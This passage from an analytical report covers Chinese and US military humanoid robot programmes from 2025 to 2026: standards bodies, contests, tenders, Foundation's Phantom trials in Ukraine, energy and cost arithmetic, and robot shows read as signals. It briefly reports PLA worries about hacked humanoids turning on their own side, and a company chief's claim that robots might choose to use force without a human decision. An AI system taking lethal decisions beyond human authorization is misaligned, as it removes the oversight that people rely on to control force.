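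The ministry's chief engineer is the chair. The five vice chairs include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui, founder of the humanoid maker Agibot. The members include Fan Chang of the 43rd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state company that supplies the PLA with electronic warfare and command systems. Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Science and Technology, all deeply involved in weapons research, each have a seat. Huawei and the surveillance company SenseTime, both under US restrictions, are also members.

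A standard is useful to an army because it shapes a product before anyone orders it. Cheung suggests that defence members of the committee might want humanoids to keep working under strong radio interference and to encrypt their link to the operator. If the standard required both, a factory robot would already meet part of a military specification, and the PLA could buy it without paying for a redesign. Cheung argues that the process will make humanoids dual-use by design.

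That argument rests on the committee's membership. The committee was less than a month old when Cheung wrote, and the article does not cite a military requirement in any standard. Defence firms also sit on civilian standards bodies in other countries, but in China a ministry chose the committee's members and chairs its meetings, and standards can determine who is eligible for public contracts. The membership is good evidence that military institutions have a say in the design of civilian humanoids, but it is too early to tell how much influence they have.

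The committee also includes a researcher from an institute of the Ministry of Emergency Management. Cheung suggests that disaster work lets China refine robots for clearing rubble and operating with poor communications while avoiding the scrutiny that a military programme would attract. Critics made almost the same point about DARPA's rescue contest. Rescue and military robots need overlapping skills, but in both countries a real need for rescue robots would be enough to explain the work.

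The promise that Unitree signed in 2022 concerned arming robots and did not mention standards, so Wang's seat does not break it. The seat does make it harder for Unitree to keep its distance from the military, because Wang, the company's founder, serves alongside a member from Beihang, a university that the House Select Committee listed among Unitree's customers.

### A contest for infiltration

NUDT and China's Academy of Military Sciences held a defence-technology forum in 2024 with a session on military uses of humanoids. In June 2025 NUDT held a university competition for humanoids. One event simulated "infiltration behind enemy lines", in which a robot had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. In another, robots would check identities, inspect discipline and patrol a military base. According to Baptista's Reuters investigation, the main source on China's military humanoids, NUDT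 described the competition as partly a proving ground for humanoids to "move toward the battlefield".

The infiltration event required much the same abilities as DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. Its stated purpose made it military, and NUDT was unusually plain about that purpose. No published results show how much the robots did on their own or whether any of them completed the task.

### Tenders and their limits

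| Date | What the PLA or an affiliate sought | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A humanoid robot, with installation and training | Whether anyone won, and which model |
| September 2025 | A perception and "dexterous operation" system for humanoids | Whether anyone won, and with what product |
| June 2026 | A system to collect and label camera, radar and motion data, for about $300,000 | Who supplied it, if anyone |

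The 2025 notices fit a research laboratory better than a fighting unit, which would need more than one robot. The September 2025 notice listed an NUDT email address as its contact.

The 2026 tender is the most interesting technically. A neural network that controls a robot learns from examples that people must record and label, for instance by marking ground the robot can cross. Factory data will not include trenches or damaged stairwells, so an army that wants its humanoids to cope with such places needs its own recordings, however good the commercial robot is. At $300,000, about one percent of what DARPA paid for LS3, the tender is a modest start.

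Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents, official publications, government records and company materials. These vary in strength as evidence. A tender shows that an institution set aside money to buy something, but not that the goods arrived, and Reuters could not determine whether the 2025 tenders were filled. A patent shows that someone thought an idea was worth protecting, and an academic paper may reflect only its writers' interests.

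The records also involve fewer institutions than their number suggests. Of the examples that Baptista describes in detail, the forum, the contest, the September 2025 notice and a paper on urban assault are all linked to NUDT. The records show a serious programme at one important university and signs of interest elsewhere in the PLA.

Outsiders have trouble checking even procurement documents. An earlier Reuters review of the PLA's demand for AI relied partly on tenders collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, and Reuters could not verify all of them (Taipei Times, 2025).

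Reuters found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. That finding is weaker than it would be for a more open army, because China restricts what people may publish about its forces. Still, state television has been eager to show armed robot dogs and would probably have shown an armed humanoid in a regular unit if one existed.

### Six robots in a building

In August 2025 researchers at NUDT's test centre in Xi'an published a model of an urban assault. In it, six "combat robots" split between two assault teams work with ground troops to clear an enemy-held building, floor by floor and room by room. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles.

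The researchers based the force on equipment they expected to be available within five to ten years, so any advantage the model gives the robots depends on assumptions about machines that do not exist yet. They did not specify the robots' weapons, the rules for opening fire, or what the robots should do when they meet civilians. These omissions matter most in the setting they chose, because soldiers clearing a building have about a second, at a few metres, to decide whether the person behind a door is a threat. A model without civilians leaves out that decision, which is the hardest part of the job.

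The paper is good evidence of the mission that some PLA researchers have in mind, and no evidence that robots could carry it out.

### Norinco's Fuxi

Norinco, whose institute won the legged group in 2016, now has a full-size humanoid called Fuxi. Company materials from August 2026 describe it as fit for sentry duty, all-weather reconnaissance, patrol and dangerous jobs. This is the clearest sign that work on military humanoids has spread from universities to the arms industry. Norinco did not answer questions from Reuters, and no order from the PLA is known.

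Fuxi can work with Norinco's teleoperation system. Remote control avoids the need for the robot to make its own decisions, which many roboticists consider the hardest problem with humanoids. The PLA demonstrated one form of remote control at an event for army cadets in Nanjing, where a robot copied the movements of a person wearing a light motion-sensing device almost at once, NextGen Defense reported.

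Copying an operator's movements suits a humanoid because its joints roughly match a person's. A soldier could make it open a door without learning a set of commands, and lack of training kept robots from being useful early on at Fukushima. But each robot fully occupies one operator, so it keeps a soldier out of danger without freeing that soldier for other work. The robot also needs a fast, steady link, because the operator has to see the result of each movement before making the next. The slow link at the 2015 Robotics Challenge would have made copying useless, and an enemy would try to jam the signal.

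On December 4, 2026, ahead of an airshow, state television showed a camouflaged humanoid crawling and moving alongside three robot wolves. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026) adds in *"포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* that developers have built prototypes for engineering, reconnaissance and defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that it is not known whether any combat unit has them.

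### What PLA writers argue

In April 2025, Defense One collected the three main arguments Chinese military writers make for humanoids. The arguments appear in articles and commentaries, which do not have the force of doctrine.

The most developed argument for military humanoids is their versatility. Wang Yonghua of the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that a robot shaped like a person can imitate human activities and so replace people in complex tasks. Researchers at NUDT added that wars increasingly take place in towns, industrial zones and farms, which people built for their own use. This argument applies DARPA's 2012 reasoning to combat, and it supports using humanoids for work that needs hands. Juo-Min Chou of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research told Reuters that robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in numbers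 for simpler reconnaissance or supply missions.

Chou's objection also weakens the argument for using humanoids in large numbers. Writers for the China Association for Science and Technology conceded that a single humanoid has little effect in an attack, but thought that large groups could greatly increase combat power, citing the success of drone swarms in Ukraine. Drones succeeded there largely because they were cheap, and the same budget would buy far more robot dogs than humanoids. Unitree's cheapest humanoid, for example, costs more than three times as much as its cheapest dog.

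Other writers stress the lives of soldiers. Zhang Yicheng wrote in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, that humanoids could draw enemy fire and be sacrificed to protect people. Another writer described the risk of casualties in street fighting on Taiwan as the biggest obstacle to unification. Drawing fire is a poor reason to build an expensive robot, because a decoy does not need working fingers or a planning system. Sparing soldiers is a much better reason, and the one the US Marines gave for their rocket test. But leaders could also be more willing to start a war if they expect to lose fewer people.

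Writers have come to foresee a larger role for humanoids. A July 2025 PLA Daily article argued that they might move from supporting combat toward taking the main part in it. It discussed how a robot could be authorised to fire at a living target after a person had verified the target. Such a robot would probably count as semi-autonomous under the US directive, as long as the person checks each target rather than approving a whole type in advance.

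PLA writers also have serious doubts. Contributors to PLA Daily have warned that AI does not understand what it is doing and confidently presents false information. Others worry about hacking and corrupted training data. One article imagined humanoids that "suddenly turn their guns on their own people". Several writers discuss Moravec's paradox, which holds that machines that can do difficult calculations may fail at things a one-year-old finds easy. They conclude that a robot fighting on its own would need something like common sense to handle the many unexpected situations in war.

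In testimony to the US-China commission in February 2025, Cheung argued that the PLA's centralised command could also slow the move to fully autonomous warfare, since commanders would have to let machines act without waiting for orders. Cheung added that Chinese robotics depended on foreign high-end actuators and AI processors. Unitree makes its own motors, so it is less dependent on foreign actuators than on foreign processors.

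In August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games in China, PLA Daily called on researchers to move technology for robotic "combatants" from laboratories to training grounds more quickly. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought humanoids were not practical battlefield systems in 2026 but could be in five to ten years, the same period the NUDT researchers had assumed.

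Wang Yonghua returned to the subject in a November 2025 commentary, writing that humanoids still had unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. They would become widespread in armies only after technical breakthroughs, lower manufacturing costs and industrial-scale production, Wang argued, and would then "stream onto the battlefield". China's civilian industry is already meeting the conditions on cost and scale, for reasons largely unrelated to the PLA. The technical problems are harder, and the army is trying to address them through small tenders for perception and training data.

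## The US Army's contest for military humanoids, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, two months after China's National University of Defense Technology held its humanoid contest, the US Army opened its own, called xTechHumanoid. It asked for prototypes of "militarized humanoids" that could work beside soldiers. The Army stated this military purpose in its call for entries, whereas critics of DARPA's rescue contest had argued over what its robots were for.

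The Army's partner was the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a joint military group formed in December 2023 that works to develop humanoids and put them to use across the armed forces. The partners mainly wanted to know what companies could already build. TechSpot reported that Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, described such contests to the press as a way to survey an industry "rather than falling victim to years-long studies".

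### Entry rules and prize money

Entrants had until October 1, 2025 to send in a five-page paper and, if they wished, a video of three to five minutes. They could propose a whole robot or a subsystem, such as sensors or a power supply. Hepburn gave the prizes as follows:

| Stage | Each prize | Maximum number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalists | $25,000 | 10 | $250,000 |
| Winning robots | $75,000 | 2 | $150,000 |
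| Winning subsystems | $30,000 | 3 | $90,000 |

The cash prizes total $490,000. The Army could also give winners follow-on contracts from a pool of up to $1.25 million. Its xTech programme had awarded more than $30 million in 45 contests since 2018, or over $660,000 per contest, so the humanoid contest offered less prize money than the average xTech contest.

Not every winner may be eligible for the follow-on contract. AviationPros' *U.S. Army xTech Humanoid Competition Announces Hydroplane as Finalist* (2026) describes the final award as a cash prize plus the offer of a Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) contract. Only for-profit small firms can hold SBIR contracts. IHMC, the only winner with a robot, is a non-profit, so it would need a company as a partner or a different kind of contract.

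US and foreign companies and non-profits could enter unless they were already under contract to the government for related work. It is unclear how the Army applied this rule to IHMC, whose robot had Navy funding. The Army may have interpreted "related work" narrowly, or the Navy funding may have been a grant rather than a contract.

### The Quantico trials and the five winners

The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists. Nine of them showed their technology on September 9 and 10, 2026, at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, according to Sun Media's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026). Marines had tried out BigDog and Spot at the same base. The Army named its winners on September 11, a day after the trials ended, according to a department release that Targeted News Service carried. InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) lists what each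 one offered:

- *IHMC* showed Alex, a humanoid with impact-resistant actuators, ballistic protection and a mix of AI and human control.
- *ACEs Group* built a power system for humanoids around energy storage that can be made larger or smaller.
- *Hydroplane* showed light, compact generators meant to supply power for long periods where resupply is difficult or under attack.
- *RAS Labs* made fingertip sensors that register pressure, an object's shape and whether it is slipping.
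- *Velocity Explorations* wrote software that turns verified information and a commander's intent into specific actions for a humanoid.

Only one of the five is a robot, although the Army had planned to award up to two prizes for robots. Either the second of these went to a company that mainly offered software, or the Army changed how it divided the prizes.

The Army eliminated most entrants at the written stage, rejecting 93 of 103 proposals based on five pages and an optional video. Nine finalists came to Quantico, and five of them won prizes. A laboratory with a good robot but a dull proposal could easily have been eliminated before anyone saw the robot walk.

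The Army's announcement, as news outlets relayed it, gave no speeds, running times or counts of falls, so nobody outside the contest can tell how well Alex performed or how far ahead of the losing robots it was. In the subtitle of *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, Terrill (2026) wrote that mass production of Terminator-like robots was still a long way off.

### Comparison with the DARPA Robotics Challenge

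| | DARPA Robotics Challenge | xTechHumanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Disaster response | Military humanoids that work beside soldiers |
| Length | About three years | About 13 months |
| Cash prizes | $3.5 million | Up to $490,000 |
| Largest prize | $2 million | $75,000 |
| Other money | About $95 million in all, including robots, simulator and events | Up to $1.25 million in later contracts |
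| Final test | The same eight tasks for every team, in public | Demonstrations to military experts |
| Published results | Scores and times | Names of the winners |

DARPA spent about 55 times as much as the Army offered in prizes and later contracts combined. The Army's figure leaves out staff and event costs, but those could not close the gap. DARPA also had to pay Boston Dynamics to build a humanoid because no company sold a capable one in 2012. By 2025, the Army could rely on companies to bring robots that private investors or other agencies had paid for.

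Both contests accepted foreign entrants, and DARPA's first event drew 26 teams from eight countries (Pellerin, 2013). DARPA's contest was much more open in its results, however. Thousands of spectators watched the finals, and researchers could study the failures afterwards. The Army's judges presumably learned similar things at Quantico, but other laboratories have no such record to study. The secrecy has an obvious military rationale, since an opponent would want to know what makes American humanoids fall over.

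### From Running Man to Alex

IHMC came second in 2015 with an Atlas that it called Running Man, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Three Teams Take Top Honors at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2015). Boston Dynamics built the robot, and IHMC supplied the software and the operators.

IHMC's next robots were its own. Nadia, named after the gymnast Nadia Comăneci, drew praise for its wide range of motion and high power for its weight, and helped IHMC win an industry award in 2025. NewsRadio 92.3 reported that November that IHMC was replacing Nadia with Alex, with money from the Office of Naval Research. Alex was meant to move better in complex surroundings and to support "operations in high-risk scenarios", which could include both chemical spills and combat.

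TechSpot reported that Alex runs entirely on custom quasi-direct-drive actuators. MIT's Cheetah robots use the same approach, which explains the term "impact-resistant" in the Army's description. Alex therefore combines two lines of defence research, on controlling a walking humanoid (which IHMC practised at Pomona) and on the motors of a running quadruped.

Ballistic protection is the only feature of Alex that a rescue robot would not need. Curry did not mention it when describing Alex in April 2026, so it may have been added for the Army. The published descriptions don't specify what the armour can stop, and protection against rifle rounds differs greatly in weight and usefulness from protection against shell fragments.

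IHMC is the clearest case of a team going from DARPA's rescue contest to a military humanoid. If the Army paid the advertised sums, the institute earned $100,000 from xTechHumanoid, a tenth of its 2015 prize. The Navy supported IHMC's humanoid Alex before the Army awarded its prize, so the military was already interested in the institute's humanoids.

### Foundation's Phantom

The largest known US military effort on humanoids is a set of research contracts worth $24 million that Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, holds with the Army, Navy and Air Force. That is about fourteen times the total money offered in xTechHumanoid. The contest's rule against existing contractors seems to have barred Foundation, though it is not known whether the company tried to enter.

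Its first model, the Phantom MK-1, is 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). It walks at 1.7 metres per second, carries 44 pounds (20 kilograms) and costs about $150,000, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. A language model turns instructions into movements, and a person can supervise or take over.

Semafor described the $24 million as a single deal with the Pentagon, while The Next Web described it as several research agreements, some of which Foundation acquired by buying another company. The agreements include tests of humanoids for breaching enemy positions, but none is a production order. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said in the BBC's *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?* that the US pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them.

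In February 2026 Foundation sent two MK-1s to Ukraine, which it called the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026) cites a *Time* report that they were first sent to support reconnaissance at the front. Pathak later said the robots had shown they could pick up supplies where soldiers are exposed to danger.

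Accounts conflict on what else the robots did there. Pathak told the BBC that the Ukrainian tests included weaponisation, while The Next Web reported that the robots performed only support tasks and that no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict. Both can be true if the armed tests took place on a range. There is good evidence that two humanoids were tested in support tasks in Ukraine, but no confirmed case of one fighting.

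Foundation's statements about who controls the use of force also conflict. The company says a person will make the final decision to use force. But Pathak told CNBC that in some urgent situations the robots would have to decide entirely on their own, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. A robot that chose and shot people on its own would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive.

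Eric Trump, a son of the president, is Foundation's chief strategy adviser, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the contracts "corruption in plain sight". Foundation replied that Eric Trump had been an investor before he became an adviser. Neither Warren's accusation nor the company's reply establishes how the Pentagon came to choose Foundation.

Foundation's production forecasts deserve caution. The company planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026 and to reach 50,000 by the end of 2027. In November 2026 it introduced the Phantom MK2, with early production due to start in early 2027, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). A few weeks earlier, it had run short of cash and paid its staff late.

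LeBlanc, a co-founder and former Marine, also said the company was in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about patrols on the southern border, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions*. Wilkins (2026) reported in August, in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, that the department was meeting humanoid makers but that any contracts were still some way off.

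### Energy

Two of the Army's five winners work on power, and the joint group plans to tackle power and energy limits next. The MK-1 lacked the battery life for long deployments. *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) explains that a humanoid's battery has to fit inside the torso, deliver sharp bursts of power to dozens of motors while also powering the computer, and still last a working shift.

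A rough formula shows why a bigger battery is only a partial answer:

running time = E / (P₀ + c × m × g × v)

E is the energy in the battery, P₀ is the power the robot uses to stand, sense and compute, m is its total mass with load, g is gravitational acceleration and v is its walking speed. The constant c measures how much energy the robot uses to walk, per unit of weight and distance. This example uses the MK-1's mass, speed and load, with illustrative values of 200 watts for P₀, 0.5 for c and 2 kilowatt-hours for E.

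| Task | Power | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Standing guard | 200 W | 10 hours |
| Walking without a load | 870 W | 2.3 hours |
| Walking with 20 kg | 1,030 W | 1.9 hours |

To walk for eight hours with that load, the robot needs a larger battery, and carrying the extra weight uses more power. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would have to weigh about 57 kilograms, compared with 10 before. Armour would add weight and so require a still larger battery. Few soldiers walk for eight hours without stopping, so the case is extreme, but it shows why standing sentry duty is a more realistic first job for a humanoid than a long patrol.

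A generator avoids the problem because fuel holds far more energy per kilogram than a battery. But it has to be quiet, since noise was the Marines' main complaint about LS3.

### Falls and unpredictable ground

At Pomona in 2015, no two-legged robot that fell got up again. InternetUA reported that Foundation's trials in Ukraine eleven years later showed that its robots needed to be able to get up after a fall, and that they also needed stronger joints and longer endurance. A contest team would lose ten minutes to a fall, but an army could lose the robot, because nobody can walk over to help it under shellfire.

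Some roboticists think the mechanical side is nearly finished. Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, wrote that the old problems of actuators, sensors and balance "are largely solved", citing Tiangong Ultra, a Chinese humanoid that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August 2026, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. The run is very strong evidence about motors and balance on a flat track. Walia's claim is less convincing for streets damaged by shelling, because robots fell often at the same games, and the weaknesses Foundation found in the field, joints and endurance, are mostly mechanical.

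Aptima, a finalist that did not win, worked on how robots walk over difficult ground. Many robots choose from a library of stored walking patterns, which fails when a foot snags on something the sensors missed. Aptima's software is meant to detect the problem and change the pattern without help from an operator. The company trains it in thousands of simulations at once, much as ETH Zurich trained ANYmal. Jordan Coker, an Aptima engineer, put the system at technology readiness level 3 or 4, on a scale where 9 means proven in use, according to *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research*. ANYmal, which has four legs rather than two, had walked through DARPA's underground course without a fall five years earlier.

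Coker also argued that the human shape is useful because a humanoid that goes in first meets many of the same obstacles as a person, so it can show the soldiers behind it what to expect. This only works if the robot fails where a person would. A robot that trips on a cable any soldier would step over gives a false warning, and a small drone could show the soldiers the cable.

### Hands

Hands are the main reason to build a humanoid instead of a robot dog, and the sensors from RAS Labs address the least obvious problem with them. When a gripper closes on a tool, its fingers hide the tool from the camera. A person can feel the tool start to slip and grip harder. A robot without a sense of touch either grips everything hard, which breaks fragile objects, or drops things.

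Foundation trains its robots with human demonstrations and says its new control system can learn one physical operation from as few as 60. That is quick for a single skill, but a job with 200 operations would need 12,000 demonstrations unless skills carry over from one operation to another. Objects and tasks would also vary far more in war than they did on the course at Pomona.

### Cost against wheels

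Ground robots carried out 66,000 combat missions in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026). The robots in regular use there have wheels, tracks or four legs. The humanoid trial involved two robots. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, wrote that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper and have a lower profile, and that power, communications and electronic warfare are basic obstacles for any robot at the front.

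The price of a Phantom is not extreme by American standards. In 2018 the US Army was preparing to pay about as much for small tracked robots, and Ghost's robot dog costs more. But supply robots in Ukraine get destroyed, so the cost per kilogram delivered is the robot's price divided by the total weight it delivers before it is lost. An MK-1 that lasts ten trips delivers 200 kilograms at $750 per kilogram. The MK2 is supposed to carry 91 kilograms, which at the same price and survival rate would cut the cost to about $165 per kilogram. A heavier load therefore strengthens the case for the humanoid more than any improvement in its hands, but wheeled robots are better suited to carrying heavy loads.

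Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that the war in Ukraine had shown the need to "manufacture quickly and cheaply", which is harder with robots that copy the human body. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies made the best case for humanoids, which is that stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors were built for human movement. Robot dogs can climb stairs, though, so this argument is strongest for ladders and closed doors.

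### Forecasts

Pathak has the shortest timetable, with Phantoms on the US front line within 12 to 18 months. Malcolm Davis, an Australian analyst, expected practical humanoid systems in five to ten years, as did the Chinese researchers who modelled an assault with six robots. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace human forces before humanoids do. Amir (2026) reached a similar view on economic grounds in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, arguing that simple machines are easier to make in large numbers.

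Most of these forecasts are compatible. Humanoids could become practical for a few jobs by the mid-2030s even if wheeled robots take over most of the work well before then. Pathak's date is the outlier, and the company behind it would have to raise money and build factories in the meantime. Davis's range is more plausible because the remaining problems are specific and several firms are working on each, though no published field test shows how fast endurance or reliability is improving.

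Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, set an earlier deadline in September 2026, when he called for the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, or by about March 2027. A single delivery under fire might meet that goal, even if a wheeled cart could have made the same trip for less.

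## Robot shows as signals between China and the United States, 2025 to 2026

The US Army named the winners of its humanoid challenge in September 2026 but published nothing about how well their machines performed. Over the same period, Chinese institutions showed robots to large audiences by running humanoids in two half marathons, putting them on the New Year television gala and holding an international robot tournament. China's armed forces and arms industry added a parade, an AI-made film about Taiwan and footage of a "robot soldier". Analysts often read such displays as messages to Washington, but a display is convincing evidence of good robots only if a country with poor ones would have struggled to stage it.

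### Sunk costs and tied hands

Any government can claim to be strong or determined, so its rivals have little reason to believe the claim. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to become more believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops, which they can't recover whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that audiences at home will punish them if they back down but not if they follow through.

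Military signals often also prepare a country for war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, notes that mobilising troops both sends a signal and improves a country's chances if war comes. A robot race in Beijing improves those chances only through what the engineers learn from it.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET applied the theory to AI and listed two further kinds of cost. Installment costs continue after the signal, for instance when the sender accepts ongoing checks on its AI chips. The sender bears reducible costs up front but can recover them later, depending on its conduct.

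Unitree's 2022 promise not to arm its robots was an attempt to tie its own hands, but there was almost no penalty for breaking it. Armies have since shown Unitree's robots with rifles, and the company's sales have grown. A tournament is closer to a reducible cost than a sunk cost, because a host that goes on to sell robots earns the money back. If China would have paid for the event anyway to help its industry, the expense is not evidence of its willingness to fight.

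Imbrie and colleagues also warn that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A rival can therefore see a threat in an event that its organisers meant as a trade fair.

### A worked example

In a simple model with invented numbers, a country gains 100 if a rival believes its robots work well, and staging any show costs it 20. The country can release an edited film, which always looks good, or hold a live contest, in which good robots succeed 90% of the time and bad robots 20%. A public failure loses the country another 50 through embarrassment.

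The expected gain from the live contest is:

good robots: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 − 20 = 65

bad robots: 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 − 20 = −40

| | Edited film, if the rival believes it | Live contest |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for a country with good robots | 80 | 65 |
| Gain for a country with bad robots | 80 | −40 |
| Who stages it | Both | Only the country with good robots |
| Rival's confidence after a success, starting from even odds | 50 percent | 100 percent |

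The country with good robots and the country with bad robots would both make the film, so a sensible rival learns nothing from it and the gain of 80 disappears. Only the country with good robots would hold the contest, because bad robots fail more often in public. Staging costs are the same in every case, so a more expensive film would not help unless the country with bad robots could not afford it.

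The result depends on the stakes. If the rival's belief were worth 400, the country with bad robots would expect to gain 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20 from the contest, so it would enter. A success would then leave the rival about 82 percent sure. Patell and Guest see the same problem with promises of restraint, because an aggressive state will make whatever sacrifice a restrained one would when the prize for deceiving others is very large.

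A contest also shows only who is good at the task it tests. A sprint helps a rival judge whether humanoids can clear a building only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated.

### What states show and what they hide

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) opens with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* to introduce the problem of secret weapons and deterrence. In the film, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the country is attacked, but it cannot deter anyone because nobody has been told about it.

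According to their later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, a state that reveals a secret capability gains political advantage but lets its rival prepare against it. States are more likely to reveal a capability when they can replace it and doubt that the rival could counter it.

A walking humanoid easily meets the first condition because anyone can buy one. Its radio link to the operator fails the second because an enemy who knows the design can jam it. By Green and Long's logic, an army would show the robot's body and keep the link secret, as both countries have done. Chinese broadcasters film robots crawling and shooting but do not describe their radios, and the US Army has not said what its winning humanoid's armour can stop. But the article is about secret weapons, so it explains the missing performance figures better than the public display of machines that were already for sale.

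*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the risk of technology spreading. For robot dogs, that risk no longer applied by the time the shows began, because the key American papers were already public.

Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may also reveal something so that its rivals waste money defending against a threat they only partly understand. There is little sign of this with humanoids. The US Army's humanoid contest paid for no defences against robots, and the joint group behind it had formed before any of these shows.

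### Six kinds of show

| Show | Who staged it | How far the result was open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing half marathons, 2025 and 2026 | Organisers in E-Town, a Beijing technology district | Open, and most robots failed in 2025 |
| Military parade, September 2025 | Communist Party leadership and the PLA | Not a test |
| Taiwan film, December 2025 | PLA Eastern Theater Command | None, since AI generated the pictures |
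| Spring Festival gala, 2026 | State television | Choreographed |
| World Humanoid Robot Games, August 2026 | Beijing organisers, with support from the city's industry officials | Open, with some remote control |
| "Robot soldier" footage, December 2026 | State television and the arms maker Norinco | Filmed and edited at a test site |

The civilian events left more to chance than the military ones. By the reasoning in the worked example, this makes them better evidence of what Chinese robots can do, even though they did not test anything specific to war.

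### The half marathons

In 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing alongside thousands of human runners, and six of the robots finished, according to *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026). A year later, a robot beat the human world record for the distance. An organiser who only wanted to look strong would not have let 15 robots drop out in front of a crowd. The 2025 failures make the 2026 record more believable because they show that the race could go wrong.

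The winning robot beat the human record, which is under an hour, so it averaged more than 5.8 metres per second over 21 kilometres. Foundation's Phantom, the humanoid that went to Ukraine, walks at 1.7 metres per second. Endurance was one of the weaknesses exposed by the Ukrainian trials, so this is the civilian result most relevant to an army. But the robots ran on a city road with no load, and a finishing time does not show whether the robot navigated by itself or how often its crew changed the battery.

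The races also show how quickly such evidence goes out of date. In standard models of signalling, the sender's hidden characteristics stay fixed, but Patell and Guest worry that a government's intentions may change. Robots change faster than governments do, and an analyst who judged Chinese humanoids by the 2025 race would have been badly wrong within a year.

### The Spring Festival gala

At China's 2026 New Year gala, a televised variety show for families, humanoid robots did flips, sparred and performed martial arts alongside people, including children. In *How China's AI-Powered Robots Could Reshape the Global Order* (2026), published in The Diplomat, Marina Zhang wrote that the performance was easy to dismiss as theatre, but argued that German chancellor Friedrich Merz's visit to Unitree days later pointed to something more consequential.

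Choreographers decide each movement of such a routine in advance, so the robots do not have to tell friend from enemy or even choose where to go next. The routine does show that they can repeat movements reliably. Producers would hardly let a 35-kilogram machine kick next to a child on national television unless they trusted it to land in the same place every time, and an injury would have embarrassed everyone involved. Because the penalty for failure was high, the gala is good evidence of this narrow skill. Merz's visit suits a commercial message better than a military one, since a chancellor who tours a robot factory is looking at a possible supplier or a competitor to German industry.

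### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games ran from August 22 to 26, 2026, in Beijing's Olympic speed-skating hall, with teams from 16 countries. Xinhua reported that 666 teams and 2,056 robots took part in 51 events and 1,301 matches. The number of teams had risen 138 percent since the first Games in 2025, and the number of robots had quadrupled.

The winning high jump in 2025 was 95.6 centimetres. At the opening ceremony in 2026, the humanoid Tiangong Ultra jumped 2.88 metres, and it later won a 400-metre race in 38.15 seconds, faster than any human has run it, according to China Securities Journal's *人形机器人赛场"淬炼" 推动应用场景落地* (2026). Its average speed in the race was about 10.5 metres per second.

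Ball games were a better test of perception than races. An Agibot humanoid played table tennis against the Olympic champion Ding Ning. Its programmers had trained it on more than 100 hours of professional play, recorded with motion-capture suits and cameras, and its software had to detect the ball, predict its path and move the whole body within milliseconds. Another company's humanoid rallied with the tennis player Zheng Jie. The PLA's 2026 tender for labelled terrain data was a small attempt to apply the same method, training on recorded data, to rougher ground. Combat is harder to train for this way because nobody can record an enemy's future tactics, whereas a table tennis ball always obeys the same physics.

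#### Autonomous legs and remote hands

Xinhua reported before the opening that the organisers required full autonomy in the athletic events. A separate programme tested dexterous hands on tasks such as stacking blocks, weighing powder, picking up beans with tweezers and opening bottles. Fang Hainan of Inspire Robots, whose robotic hands more than ten teams used, told China Securities Journal that most of these events required teleoperation.

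At the Games in Beijing, robots ran on a track without human control, but people still controlled most of the robots' hands. This weakens the case for seeing the Games as a preview of robot infantry, because armies that want a humanoid instead of a robot dog mainly want its hands.

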